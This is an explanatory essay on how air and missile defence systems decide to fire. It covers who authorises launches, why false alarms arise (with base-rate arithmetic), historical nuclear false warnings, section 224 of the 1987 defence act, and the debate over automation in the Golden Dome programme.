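# Human Control of Autonomous Air Defence: Who Authorises a Launch, and How False Alarms Are Caught

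## How an air-defence system decides to fire, and where false alarms come from

Air defence systems detect and destroy hostile aircraft, missiles and drones before they reach their targets. A typical ground-based or shipborne system has search and tracking radars, a command post where computers and a crew interpret the radar data, and launchers that fire missiles or shells. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) cites a figure from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) that 89 states operate such systems.

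A crew may have minutes or only seconds to respond to an attack, and for most of that time it sees the aircraft only as a symbol on a screen. Two kinds of mistake are possible. In a false positive, the crew or the machine mistakes a harmless object for a threat, such as a friendly aircraft, an airliner, a bird, or a radar ghost (an echo with no real object behind it). In a missed threat, the defenders fail to recognise a real attack or fire too late. False positives have killed hundreds of people, including everyone aboard Iran Air 655 in 1988 and Ukraine International 752 in 2020.

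Two proposals aim to reduce such shootings. One is to leave the decision to use force to an accountable political leader or commander, and keep it separate from the machinery that carries it out. The other is red-team testing, in which a separate team tries, before a system enters service, to make it classify harmless objects as threats. How much either can achieve depends on where in the process the errors arise.

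### One radar track, from first echo to launch

The U.S. Army's (2020) field manual on air and missile defence divides an engagement into six steps: surveil, detect, track and identify, evaluate the threat and assign a weapon, engage, and assess. In an invented example, an airliner with a broken transponder, the radio that answers identification queries, has strayed from its air corridor and is heading for an air base that a missile battery protects. Radar first detects it 100 kilometres from the base, flying at 250 metres a second. The battery's commander wants to stop any attacker at least 40 kilometres from the base. The airliner will cross that line in 240 seconds, and an interceptor averaging 1,000 metres a second needs 40 seconds to get there, so the crew has 200 seconds from detection to decide whether to fire.

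Machines do almost all the surveillance and detection. The radar picks up echoes, and software, or sometimes an operator, judges whether successive echoes come from one object. If they do, the display shows a track, which is a digital record of position, speed and heading that other units can share. People contribute earlier, by choosing where to place the radar and which directions to watch. Birds and false echoes can also become tracks, because any consistent run of echoes can produce one. Suppose ten seconds have passed by the time the track appears.

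Working out what the track is takes longer. To classify it, or determine what type of object it is, the computer compares its speed, height and path with stored profiles. Identification is a separate step that determines whether the object is friendly, enemy or neutral. A ballistic missile's trajectory is more or less enough to identify it, but an aircraft's flight path is not, because both sides may fly the same type.

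Crews identify aircraft in two ways. Positive identification rests on evidence from the aircraft itself, such as a visual sighting or its electronic emissions. Procedural identification rests on whether the aircraft keeps to agreed routes, heights and times. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), the doctrine common to all the US services, an aircraft that keeps the rules counts as friendly, and crews may assume that one that breaks them is hostile if nothing else identifies it. (A newer edition appeared in April 2023, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations*.)

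The best-known tool for positive identification is identification friend or foe (IFF). The defenders send a coded radio query, and the transponder on a friendly aircraft sends back a coded reply. A correct reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is much weaker evidence that it is an enemy, because a friendly transponder can be broken, switched off or set to the wrong code, and an airliner carries no military code. The U.S. Army nevertheless lists failure to give an appropriate friendly code among the grounds on which a commander may declare an aircraft hostile, along with beginning an attack and appearing to be in an attack posture.

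The airliner now fails every check because it sends no reply, is off its route, and is heading towards the base. One faulty radio and one navigation error have made it look like an attacker. Suppose the display marks it as hostile after 60 seconds, with 140 seconds left. The label can also spread to nearby aircraft, because some commanders allow "formation assessment", in which a crew applies the identity of one track to others flying close to it.

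Some systems, including Patriot, can assign the label with no person involved. Patriot is the US Army missile system whose crews shot down friendly aircraft over Iraq in 2003. The Joint Chiefs of Staff accepted that automatic identification saves work and time in a crowded sky, but warned that it can also lead to friendly fire, attacks on civilians, or mistaken protection of an enemy.

The computer next predicts what the track could hit and when it would arrive, ranks it against other threats and proposes a launcher. An officer can check the proposal, though in a heavy attack the ranking largely follows parameters that people entered beforehand. The decision to authorise a launch then goes to someone with the power to order fire. If threat evaluation took 20 seconds, that person has two minutes to look at the evidence, ask for more and decide. That is enough time to match the radar contact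 with a voice report from air traffic control, if someone thinks to do it and the line works.

The launcher fires on the order to engage, but some missiles can still be stopped in flight. The emergency order "hold fire" requires a crew to stop missiles already in the air if the technology allows it. "Cease fire" ends further launches but lets missiles already in the air continue. A crew cannot stop a Stinger, a small missile that guides itself after launch. Finally, the crew assesses whether the target is gone and whether to shoot again.

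The same sequence takes only seconds against a fast missile. Close-in systems, the last line of defence for a ship or base, have a range of up to about 15 kilometres, which a missile flying at 1,000 metres a second covers in 15 seconds. Bode and Watts report that five of these systems (Crotale, Kashtan-M, Goalkeeper, Rapier and Pantsir-S1) take around six seconds from detection to engagement in automatic mode. The figure for the long-range Russian S-400 is nine to ten seconds. These times cover the whole sequence, so any human deliberation would have to fit within them.

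### Who may order fire, and how far in advance

American doctrine splits permission to shoot into separate authorities. Identification authority is the power to label a track. Commit authority lets a commander prepare an engagement, for instance by sending a fighter to intercept or telling a battery to aim. Engagement authority, held at a named level of command, is the power to order fire on a particular target. The Joint Chiefs of Staff treated the decision to fire as separate even when one unit held both commit and engagement authority. A senior commander could also delegate commit authority and keep engagement authority, so that a junior unit did not escalate a conflict by accident.

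Who holds engagement authority depends mostly on how much time there is to decide. Under the 2017 doctrine, a sector air-defence commander or someone more senior normally held it for enemy aircraft, the missile battery for ballistic missiles, and the lowest short-range unit for cruise missiles and drones. The U.S. Army explains that crews of Avenger, a short-range missile vehicle, and of the guns that shoot down rockets and mortar shells cannot wait for an answer to come down the chain of command. So the battery in the invented case would have to ask permission before firing at the airliner, while a short-range crew facing a drone probably would not.

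A standing order, the weapons control status, tells crews when they may fire. Under "weapons hold" they may fire only in self-defence or on a superior's order. Under "weapons tight", the normal status, they may fire only at targets identified as hostile. Under "weapons free" they may fire at anything not positively identified as friendly. A stray airliner is therefore a permitted target under weapons free unless the crew positively identifies it as friendly. Under weapons tight, it becomes a permitted target only if it is misidentified as hostile. Weapons hold protects it most, but a crew that sincerely believes the airliner is attacking them may still fire in self-defence.

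Whether a unit must also ask permission depends on the mode of control. In centralised control, a higher headquarters has to authorise each engagement. In decentralised control, the headquarters monitors engagements and steps in only by exception, for example to protect a friendly aircraft or to stop two batteries from firing at the same target. The Army uses "autonomous operations" to mean that a unit has lost all contact with its headquarters and its commander has to decide alone under the existing rules. The term does not refer to machines choosing targets, as readers familiar with the debate on autonomous weapons might assume.

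None of these officers gives political authorisation, which is the decision by an elected or appointed civilian leader to allow force, against a given target or in given conditions. Technical execution is the detection, tracking, aiming and firing that carry out an authorised engagement. Political authorisation can be a separate step for each shot, as in the American defence against long-range missiles, where the authority to fire originates with the president. Or leaders can set conditions in advance, which pass down through commanders as rules of engagement and reach the battery as a weapons control status. Almost all air defence works in this second way, because no minister could respond often enough to authorise each shot.

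*Machines Under Command*, an opinion article in The American Mind, presents authorising fire in advance as a ready-made answer to the problem of autonomous weapons. It argues that armies do not make soldiers seek approval for every shot, and that the commander who sets the weapons control status has made the controlling judgement and is responsible for the consequences. Weapons free might suit a strait almost empty of civilian ships, and weapons hold a crowded city. The argument is persuasive about responsibility but weaker as a defence against false positives, because a status depends on the target having been identified correctly. A crew under weapons tight may follow its orders exactly and still fire at an airliner wrongly marked hostile.

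Other controls can limit the damage from a wrong label. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by SIPRI and the International Committee of the Red Cross, recommends combining three kinds: limits on the weapon (which types of target, over what area, for how long), limits on the surroundings (such as keeping civilians out), and live supervision by someone who can intervene. Closing the airspace to civil flights would be a control on the surroundings. The study also notes that a person who gives permission in advance, by switching on an autonomous weapon, does not know exactly what it will strike, or when, or where.

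### Approval, veto and the automatic mode

Modes of control concern a headquarters and its units, whereas the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" describe how a crew relates to its own machine. A system with a human in the loop cannot fire until a person approves, while one with a human on the loop fires unless a supervising person stops it. A battery under decentralised control may still need a crew member to approve each launch, or it may run in automatic mode while the crew watches.

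In their scale of human control, Bode and Watts put a person who approves a target picked by the machine *on* the loop, whereas the definition just given would put that person *in* it. They do so because, when the system runs at machine speed, the need for approval can turn into a brief chance to object.

Automatic modes are well established in air defence. Bode and Watts catalogued 28 air-defence systems that at least 60 states have operated: 11 close-in systems, 11 area-defence systems that protect a region or a formation, and 6 systems against ballistic missiles. They found automatic operation in all three groups. Close-in systems such as the American Phalanx, in service since 1980, can run in manual mode, where an operator authorises the launch, or in automatic mode, where the system detects and fires within limits that people have programmed. The manufacturer had built more than 850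 Phalanx systems by 2017. Patriot also has an automatic mode. Among the ballistic missile defences, Israel's Arrow and the US Navy's Aegis can operate automatically in certain circumstances, and the designers of an Indian system have described it as so automated that a person may be needed only to abort an interception.

The catalogue does not show how often crews use these modes. It draws on open sources, including manufacturers' marketing, and includes a warning that such material may overstate or understate what a system can do. Its 28 systems are not a random sample, because they were chosen partly to include some that had shot down airliners. A system with an automatic mode may also spend its whole service life in manual. In 2014, Lord Astor of Hever, answering a parliamentary question for the British Ministry of Defence, stated that a person had to authorise weapons release even with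 Phalanx. The catalogue does establish that the capability was widespread by early 2021, and that crews who switch it on have a few seconds to object.

### Why so many alarms are false

Any classifier, whether a person or a program, has to decide how much evidence is enough to call a track hostile. Requiring overwhelming evidence lets some real attackers through, while accepting weaker evidence catches more attackers but also misidentifies more airliners. Only better evidence can eliminate both errors. The Joint Chiefs of Staff thought that in a mass attack by aircraft and cruise missiles, perhaps with nuclear, chemical or biological warheads, it might be necessary to accept less certain identification, and more risk of friendly fire, to keep a single "leaker" from reaching its target.

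How bad the trade is depends on how many harmless objects are in the sky, and here intuition tends to fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system observes 10,000 harmless tracks and 10 missiles. Its classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless tracks and catches 90% of the missiles. That sounds excellent. It gives 10 false alarms (0.001 × 10,000) and 9 real ones (0.9 × 10), with one missile missed. Of the 19 alarms, 10 are false, or about 53%. In general:

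share of alarms that are false = (harmless tracks × false-alarm rate) ÷ (harmless tracks × false-alarm rate + missiles × detection rate)

The classifier is right about 99.9% of harmless tracks, but an officer who trusts its alarms will still be wrong more often than right, because harmless tracks outnumber missiles by a thousand to one. Among 10,000 harmless tracks and 10 missiles, it catches 9 missiles and raises 10 false alarms on average. Lowering the threshold so that it catches 99% of missiles but flags 1% of harmless tracks raises those averages to 9.9 missiles and 100 false alarms. Whether catching the extra 0.9 missiles justifies 90 more false alarms depends on what the missiles carry.

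By the same arithmetic, an alarm is more trustworthy when there are more missiles in the sky. With 1,000 missiles, the original classifier, unchanged, would raise 900 real alarms and 10 false ones, so only about 1% of its alarms would be false. Settings that make sense at the height of an attack become dangerous before or after it, when the sky is full of ordinary traffic.

### What a second check adds

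The obvious remedy is to have somebody else look before the system fires. Return to the 10 false alarms and suppose that a second checker, using separate information, wrongly passes 5% of them. On average half a false alarm survives. Now suppose instead that the checker sees only the display that the first operator saw, and passes 80%. Eight survive. Assume for the moment that both checkers pass all nine real alarms:

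| Check before firing | False alarms left | Real alarms left | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 9 | 53% |
| Independent information | 0.5 | 9 | 5% |
| Same display | 8 | 9 | 47% |

The 5% and 80% figures are invented, but the reason for the gap is real. Multiplying the two error rates together is valid only if the checker's mistakes are unrelated to the machine's. In the airliner case, a second officer with the same screen sees the same hostile symbol, missing IFF reply and heading toward the base, so is likely to make the same mistake. Being more senior or sitting in a different building does not help. Such a checker may catch a few slips that were visible on the screen, but a separate authoriser needs independent information to cut false positives by much.

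The table doesn't include the real alarms that a cautious checker will sometimes reject. If the independent checker wrongly rejects one in ten real alarms, then of the nine missiles the classifier caught, an average of 0.9 will get through, in addition to the one it missed.

Independent information can come from an air traffic control voice report or from a camera. The French company Thales, promoting an upgrade to its Crotale system, points out that radar shows only that something is flying, while an infrared camera can show whether it is a dangerous aircraft or a toy drone. In *Requirements for the Command and Control of the UK's Ground-Based Air Defence*, written for the London defence think tank RUSI, Jack Watling and Sidharth Kaushal advise the British Army not to depend on a few dedicated radars, which an enemy can suppress, or isolate and deceive. They want it to merge data from aircraft,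 acoustic sensors and other equipment across the forces. That should make the picture more reliable, but it does not by itself make a second checker independent, because if the headquarters and the battery both look at the same merged picture, an error in it reaches both.

Getting separate evidence also takes time. The officer considering the airliner has about two minutes, which may be enough to call air traffic control. The crew of a six-second close-in system does not have time to call, so the system must be given the information it needs about civil flights and friendly sorties before anyone switches it to automatic.

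## Launch authority held by civilian leaders: nuclear weapons and missile defence

Political leaders seldom approve individual shots in air defence. A hijacked airliner is one exception, and a long-range missile attack may be another. A nuclear launch normally requires a civilian leader's order, and since the 1960s the United States has built up procedures and hardware to separate that decision from the crews who would carry it out. These safeguards protect strongly against a launch that nobody authorised, but much less against one that a president authorises because of a false warning. Missile defence shares this weakness and leaves far less time to discover the mistake.

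### From the president to the launch crew

In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. The president would normally consult advisers by phone first, but does not need the agreement of Congress, the secretary of defense or any general. A military aide stays nearby with a briefcase, nicknamed the "football", which holds the attack options and communications equipment. The president carries a card of codes known as the "biscuit".

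Once the president has chosen an option, an officer in the Pentagon's command centre reads out a challenge, such as two letters, and the president answers with the matching letters from the card. These authentication codes only confirm that the speaker is the person entitled to give the order. The command centre then sends the forces a short coded message with the chosen plan, the launch time and the codes the crews need. In a Minuteman control centre, from which the Air Force would fire its land-based missiles, two officers check the message against codes from a locked safe. If everything matches, they unlock the missiles and turn their keys at the same time, using switches too far apart for one person to reach both. Crews in two control centres normally have to do this before any missile can launch. The missiles could launch about five minutes after the president's order.

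The paired keys are one use of the two-person rule. Nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or with launch codes, and each member of a pair must know enough to notice if the other does something wrong. The rule covers guards and maintenance crews as well as launch officers, but not the president. It also does not require launch crews to judge the order. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to be a Minuteman launch officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course and later discharged him.

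Permissive action links are coded locks on nuclear weapons. In 1960, members of Congress visiting NATO bases in Europe found American nuclear bombs loaded on allied aircraft, with little more than a single American sentry to stop a pilot from taking off with one. President Kennedy ordered the locks for weapons in Europe in June 1962. The lock keeps the weapon from arming until someone enters the right code, so a thief, a rogue pilot or an ally acting alone could not use it. Later versions also disable the weapon after several wrong guesses.

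Commanders have not always welcomed such locks, because a lost code could also stop a legitimate launch. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, wrote in 2004 that Strategic Air Command had set the missiles' unlock code to eight zeros until 1977, which would have made the lock nearly useless. The Air Force has denied that crews ever used such a code. Presidents have also sometimes given permission in advance. An early case came from air defence, where lack of time weakened the rule of personal authorisation. In 1956 President Eisenhower approved the use of nuclear weapons to defend American airspace without a fresh order from him, because Soviet bombers might arrive before anyone could reach him.

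### The false warnings of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, computers at the North American air-defence command (NORAD), inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, showed a large Soviet missile attack. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. Missile crews went on higher alert. Fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. Officers checked with the satellite and radar stations that would have detected a real attack, and none had detected one. They took about six minutes to establish that the warning was false. Simulated attack data from a test had entered the live system.

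The next alarm came on 3 June 1980, when displays at Strategic Air Command showed incoming missiles, in numbers that kept changing, while NORAD's own displays showed no attack. Bomber crews started their engines. The fault recurred three days later, and engineers traced it to a 46-cent computer chip in NORAD's communications equipment. NORAD checked the line by continually sending messages in the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles, and the failed chip had changed some of the zeros to twos.

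During one of these alarms (accounts differ on which), an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, to report 220 missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was about to phone the president when he learned in a third call that the other warning systems showed nothing.

If Carter had taken that call and ordered retaliation, every safeguard described above would have worked as designed. The president's reply would have matched the challenge, the codes in the message would have matched those in the safes, two officers in each control centre would have turned their keys, and the locks would have opened. A code proves that an order is genuine, but not that the missiles that prompted it exist.

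Independent evidence exposed the mistake on both occasions. The United States looks for confirmation from both satellites, which detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust, and ground radars, which pick up echoes from the missile itself. Because these sensors work on different physical principles, a cloud that reflects sunlight into a satellite's telescope will not also produce a radar track. Confirmation takes time because the radars cannot detect a missile until it rises above their horizon. After 1979, NORAD also moved its software testing to a separate site so that simulated attacks would no longer run on the computers used to detect real ones.

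On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet command centre when a new satellite system reported one American missile launch, and then four more. He had to judge the warning before ground radars could help check it. He reported it as a false alarm because he doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with five missiles, he did not fully trust the new system, and the radars had detected nothing. Investigators later attributed the warning to sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

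Petrov had no authority to launch anything. He was part of the warning system, and he stopped a false warning from reaching the people who did. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, suggests that people who ask for a human in the loop have someone like Petrov in mind. The 2024 joint statement by the United States and China that artificial intelligence (AI) should not have authority to launch nuclear weapons is based on the same hope that the human involved will act as he did.

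Keating contrasts this with an incident that CNN reported in September 2026. During the war with Iran, the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship because an analyst, using AI, had wrongly concluded that it carried parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Military aircraft were already in the air when someone found the error. People made every decision in that case too. The incident did not involve missile warning, and CNN could not say exactly how the analyst had used the software. Still, it is closer to 1979 than to 1983, because the people in charge were acting sensibly on information that was already wrong when it reached them.

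### The 1984 hearing and section 224

A president who receives a nuclear warning may have several minutes to decide on retaliation. When the Reagan administration proposed to shoot missiles down shortly after launch, senators wondered whether the president would have any time to decide. Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), announced in 1983, researched defences, including weapons in orbit, against Soviet missiles. The most attractive time to hit a missile was during its boost phase, the first few minutes of flight while the engines burn. The exhaust is then easy to see, and one hit destroys all the warheads and decoys before they separate. But even the slow-burning Soviet missiles of the time finished their boost phase in about five minutes.

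In April 1984, George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, and Robert Cooper, the head of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, conceded to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that computers might have to make the decision to fire. Senator Paul Tsongas suggested running R2-D2, the robot from *Star Wars*, for president, since it would at least be on line all the time. He asked whether anyone had told Reagan that he was out of the decision, and Keyworth replied that he himself certainly had not.

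Senator Joseph Biden pressed the witnesses on whether a mistake might provoke the Soviet Union into a real attack. When he asked them to imagine the president making such a mistake, Cooper answered that the technology might make that impossible. The history of false warnings gives little support to this. In 1979 a NORAD computer displayed test data, and in 1980 another sent its data through a broken chip. Neither fault was an error of judgement that a better program would have avoided.

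Three years later, Congress wrote a limit into law in section 224 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Years 1988 and 1989* (1987), Public Law 100-180. The section, headed "SDI architecture to require human decision making", covers command and control systems for strategic defence against ballistic missiles "in the boost or post-boost phase". Federal agencies may not "plan for, fund, or otherwise support" the development of any such system that would let the defences "initiate the directing of damaging or lethal fire" without an "affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority".

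Section 224 appears to be still in force. The government's compilation of the act, dated February 2025, prints it in full and marks a neighbouring provision, section 222, as repealed. The United States Code could give a different impression, because its newer official text, govinfo's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, only summarises the section, saying in the past tense that it "prohibited" such work. The earlier edition reproduced in Justia's *Weapons development and procurement schedules* (2017) gives the section word for word.

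The change of tense is editorial. The Code's editors now summarise many old provisions this way. When Congress has repealed one, they generally say so and cite the repealing act, but they cite none for section 224. Counsel Stack's *10 U.S.C. · Chapter 321*, a later copy of the same notes, cites none either, though it already includes a repeal from the defence act of December 2025.

That act also rewrote national missile defence policy to match the goals of Golden Dome, President Trump's programme for a shield over the whole country, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Strengthening Strategic Deterrence, Missile Defense, & National Defense Space Capabilities*. As far as the Code shows, Congress left the human decision requirement unchanged while revising this area of law. Justia records that in 1996 Congress did repeal another control from 1987, section 226, which had barred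 the Pentagon from deploying an anti-ballistic missile system without specific authorisation by law.

Section 224 is narrower than its heading suggests. It covers the boost phase and the post-boost phase, when the last stage releases its warheads one by one, but not the long coast through space or the descent. It does not require a decision by the president, or by any civilian, because the "appropriate level of authority" could be a colonel. It also does not define an affirmative human decision, so it could require somebody to approve each engagement or, on a looser reading, only require a commander to switch the system to automatic when an attack seems likely.

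Section 224 is broad in one respect, because it restricts what agencies may develop and so applies to what a control system would permit as well as to how crews use it. An automatic boost-phase mode could break the law even if nobody ever switched it on. Only Congress can change section 224, whereas the Pentagon can rewrite its own policy on autonomous weapons, set out in Directive 3000.09.

### Who may fire today's interceptors, and how many seconds they have

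The United States now defends its territory against long-range missiles with 44 interceptors in underground silos, most at Fort Greely in Alaska and the rest at Vandenberg in California. They are designed to destroy a warhead by colliding with it in midcourse, while it coasts through space, so Section 224 does not apply to them.

Authority to fire the interceptors starts with the president and can pass through the secretary of defense to the commander of US Northern Command, the four-star general or admiral responsible for defending North America. The commander may then release interceptors without calling the White House, provided the attack meets the conditions in the standing orders. Those conditions are not public. Soldiers in Colorado and Alaska carry out the engagement. As in most air defence, this is political authorisation given in advance, but the authority to fire a Patriot is delegated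 to a much lower rank.

Delegation that far up is practical because midcourse lasts a long time. In a simplified example, a missile covers 10,000 kilometres in 1,800 seconds, and interceptors near its target average 6 kilometres a second. The example ignores the curve of the flight paths and the time the interceptor needs to speed up. Radars have a track good enough to fire on 400 seconds after the missile's launch, and the defenders want the collision no later than 1,500 seconds after launch. By then the missile is about 1,670 kilometres from its target, a distance an interceptor can cover in 280 seconds. The defenders must therefore fire by 1,220 seconds, which gives the commander 820 seconds, almost 14 minutes, to decide.

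The commander would not want to wait that long, because a miss would leave no time for another try. Suppose it takes 100 seconds to see whether the first interceptor hit and to order a second. The first interceptor must then reach the missile by 1,120 seconds, when the missile is still almost 3,800 kilometres away. The interceptor needs 630 seconds to get there, so it must launch by 490 seconds. This cuts the time available for the launch decision from 820 seconds to 90. Firing several interceptors at once recovers some of that time, but uses up a small stock.

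In the boost phase there is no such choice. The time left for a decision is:

decision time = engine burn time − time to a usable track − interceptor flight time

A solid-fuel intercontinental missile burns for about 180 seconds and a liquid-fuel one for about 240. We assume that satellites take 65 seconds in all to detect the exhaust and determine where the missile is heading. An orbiting interceptor that averages 5 kilometres a second needs 100 seconds to reach a missile 500 kilometres away. The table counts seconds from the missile's launch.

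| Intercept | Track good enough to fire | Latest launch of interceptor | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boost phase, solid fuel, interceptor 500 km away | 65 | 80 | 15 |
| Boost phase, solid fuel, interceptor 300 km away | 65 | 120 | 55 |
| Boost phase, liquid fuel, interceptor 500 km away | 65 | 140 | 75 |
| Midcourse, leaving time for a second try | 400 | 490 | 90 |
| Midcourse, one late shot | 400 | 1,220 | 820 |

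The inputs are round figures chosen for illustration, but the contrast between the rows does not depend much on their exact values. A real defender would also want a margin before the engines stop. In 1979 it took about 360 seconds to find out that the attack was not real, so a commander with 820 seconds could wait for that answer, but one with 15 or even 90 seconds could not.

A government could give a person time to decide on a launch during the boost phase, but it would need hundreds more satellites. With no pause, an interceptor in this example has 115 seconds to fly before the solid-fuel missile burns out, and can reach targets up to 575 kilometres away. If a person takes 30 seconds to decide, the interceptor has 85 seconds and can reach only 425 kilometres. The area each interceptor can cover shrinks with the square of that distance, so the defender needs about 1.8 times as many in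 orbit (575² ÷ 425²).

Another problem is that the decision would rest on satellites that detect heat, because ground radars usually cannot yet see a missile that is still boosting. The Soviet satellites that misled the system in 1983 were of that general type. Modern sensors are far better, and several satellites looking from different angles can rule out a reflection that fools one of them. But confirmation from a different kind of sensor, which settled the American alarms, would usually arrive too late, even with more satellites.

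### Golden Dome's adjustable automation

Golden Dome would bring back boost-phase defence. President Trump ordered the programme in January 2025, and its director, General Michael Guetlein, told a Senate subcommittee that it would cost about $185 billion through 2035. *Fiscal Year 2027 Missile Defense Activities* (Guetlein, 2026) describes a "system of systems" that would link existing radars and interceptors with new ones on the ground and in orbit. Earlier American defences were designed to stop a few missiles from North Korea or Iran, but Golden Dome is also meant to counter the much larger arsenals of Russia and China.

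Twelve companies are still competing to build the orbital part. They hold prototype contracts worth up to $3.2 billion for interceptors that could strike in the boost phase, in midcourse, or during the glide of a manoeuvring hypersonic missile. In August 2026 all the competitors passed the first of four tests, which covered design and components. Guetlein said the government would decide on production only after the interceptors had worked in space and as part of the wider system, and only if they proved affordable.

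At the same event, reported in Defense Daily's *Golden Dome’s Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI* (2026), Guetlein said that AI would combine the sensor data and that operators could choose how much of the process to automate, "from none to fully automated". He expected them to move towards full automation as a battle became too fast for people to keep up with.

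Guetlein returned to the idea at an Air and Space Forces Association conference in September, saying that control could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime, with automation increasing as the threat accelerated. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, quote these remarks and conclude that the argument about Golden Dome has moved from whether to build it to how it should decide.

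Even at the setting with the least automation, a person approving a shot could see only the software's output. At an industry symposium in August 2025, Dan Wald of the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton described moving people from in the loop to on the loop. The software would recommend intercepts, and the number of people needed would fall from about a dozen to two. Defense One's *New Golden Dome details emerge from industry day* (2025) reports his remarks, along with Pentagon slides on an "AI-Enabled Fire Control Concept" that officials did not explain further. A smaller crew costs less and acts faster, but it leaves fewer people who might call a radar station to check what it is detecting.

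The Army has described a different approach, in which the limits are part of the software. Major General Frank Lozano, then in charge of the Army's missile programmes, told Defense News in March 2025 that his staff would list every function operators perform at their terminals, identify the data behind each one, and write down how that data should lead to a decision. Programmers would then turn this into code. The software would have to detect when it was not authorised to decide and return the decision to a person.

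Lozano's approach suits a division between political authorisation and technical execution better than a single scale of autonomy does. Software could assign interceptors to missiles by itself while a commander kept the decision to open fire. However, this only helps if the commander has time to respond. If there are only 15 seconds to act, handing the decision back to the commander may have the same effect as not firing.

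A fully automated setting also raises a problem under section 224 if it includes interceptors that fire in the boost phase. The control system would then permit fire without a human decision on the particular missile, and on the strict reading no agency may fund its development. The Pentagon could reply that the officer who selects full automation has made the affirmative decision. That reading is possible, but it would remove most of the section's effect, since someone switches on every automatic weapon. It is also hard to reconcile with the 1984 hearing, where the senators objected to a computer deciding in the president's place, not to a computer switching itself on. Congress could settle the matter by defining "affirmative decision" or by repealing the section.

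In his testimony, Guetlein does not say who may release Golden Dome's interceptors. He describes close cooperation with US Northern Command, which has lent the programme a major general and placed officers in the programme's office. In August he left the choice of automation to "the warfighter", a general term for military operators. If the system can run without approval for each shot, choosing that setting is the most important decision, and Guetlein does not reserve it for a civilian in these statements.

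### A missed warhead or a false intercept

The case for speed rests on the size of the attack as well as its pace. One participant in the Pentagon's industry day told Defense One that the problem had grown from a handful of North Korean or Iranian missiles to perhaps hundreds from Russia or China. When missiles, decoys and debris are in the sky together, a person or a system has to decide which interceptor goes after which object. Gopalaswamy and Dant, who support Golden Dome, think such an attack would leave no time for a human to decide on each shot. Major General Mark Piper of NORAD has argued for replacing isolated systems that depend on human-speed decisions with an automated network that can respond in milliseconds, according to La Nación's *General Guetlein, del Departamento de Guerra estadounidense*.

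An attack may also kill the person whose approval the system is waiting for. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) lists decapitation, a strike meant to kill a country's leaders, among the attacks the shield is supposed to stop. A missile from a submarine off the coast could reach Washington in about ten minutes. A defence that needed a president's approval for each shot might fail in that case. This is a good reason to delegate authority beforehand, but not by itself a reason to delegate it to a machine, because a commander in Colorado would survive a strike on Washington.

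Supporters can add that a mistaken interception is a much smaller error than a mistaken nuclear strike. Today's interceptors carry no explosive warhead, and one launched at a false radar target hits nothing and burns up or falls into the sea. Guetlein argues that the shield would "expand decision space". The argument has some merit, because a president who expects the defences to stop a small attack has less reason to retaliate before the first warhead lands. On this view, interceptors that launch quickly, even too readily, would make the nuclear decision slower and safer.

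That argument is strong in midcourse and strongest for objects already falling towards an American city. It is weaker in the boost phase, when the target may still be over the country that launched it and nobody can yet be sure where it is going. More than 250 rockets were launched towards orbit in 2024, and in a normal year no country attacks another with an intercontinental missile. If a classifier wrongly flagged 1% of those launches, it would raise two or three alarms a year, all false. Many of the rockets resemble missiles because they were developed from them. The Soyuz that carries astronauts from Kazakhstan belongs to the same family as the first Soviet intercontinental missile. If an American interceptor destroyed a Soyuz or a Chinese satellite launcher, the United States would have attacked another nuclear power in peacetime and might have killed astronauts aboard.

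Advance notice of launches prevents most such confusion, but only if it reaches the people watching the radar. In January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a research rocket that Norwegian and American scientists had sent up to study the northern lights. Norway had told Moscow about the launch weeks before, but the message had not reached the radar crews, and the alarm went as far as President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. In the few minutes Yeltsin had, the rocket's path turned away from Russia. An automatic boost-phase defence would have had to act before then.

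A false intercept might also alarm Russia or China. Their officers would see American weapons firing from orbit, or interceptors rising from Alaska in their direction, and might suspect an attempt to blind their satellites or weaken their retaliation before a first strike. They would then have minutes to judge their own warning. Nobody has fired an interceptor at another nuclear power's rocket by mistake, so there is no record of how a government would respond. Tom Nichols, a critic quoted by Defense One, worries that the system could destabilise nuclear deterrence even if it never fires in error.

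The disagreement comes down largely to how bad a false intercept would be. Let *p* be the probability that a track is a real attacking missile, *M* the harm if its warhead lands, *k* the chance that an interceptor stops it, and *F* the harm done by firing at a harmless object. Firing is the better choice when *p* × *k* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which rearranges to:

*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *k* × *M*)

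If the interceptor works half the time and a false intercept is a hundredth as bad as a lost city, the defender should fire at anything with more than about a 2% chance of being real. If a false intercept could start a nuclear exchange and is on average as bad as a lost city, the threshold rises to 67%. People who agree about the sensors and the timing can therefore still disagree about the threshold. That disagreement is political because it concerns how Moscow or Beijing would react and how much risk of that to accept, and technical skill gives an operator no special authority to decide it.

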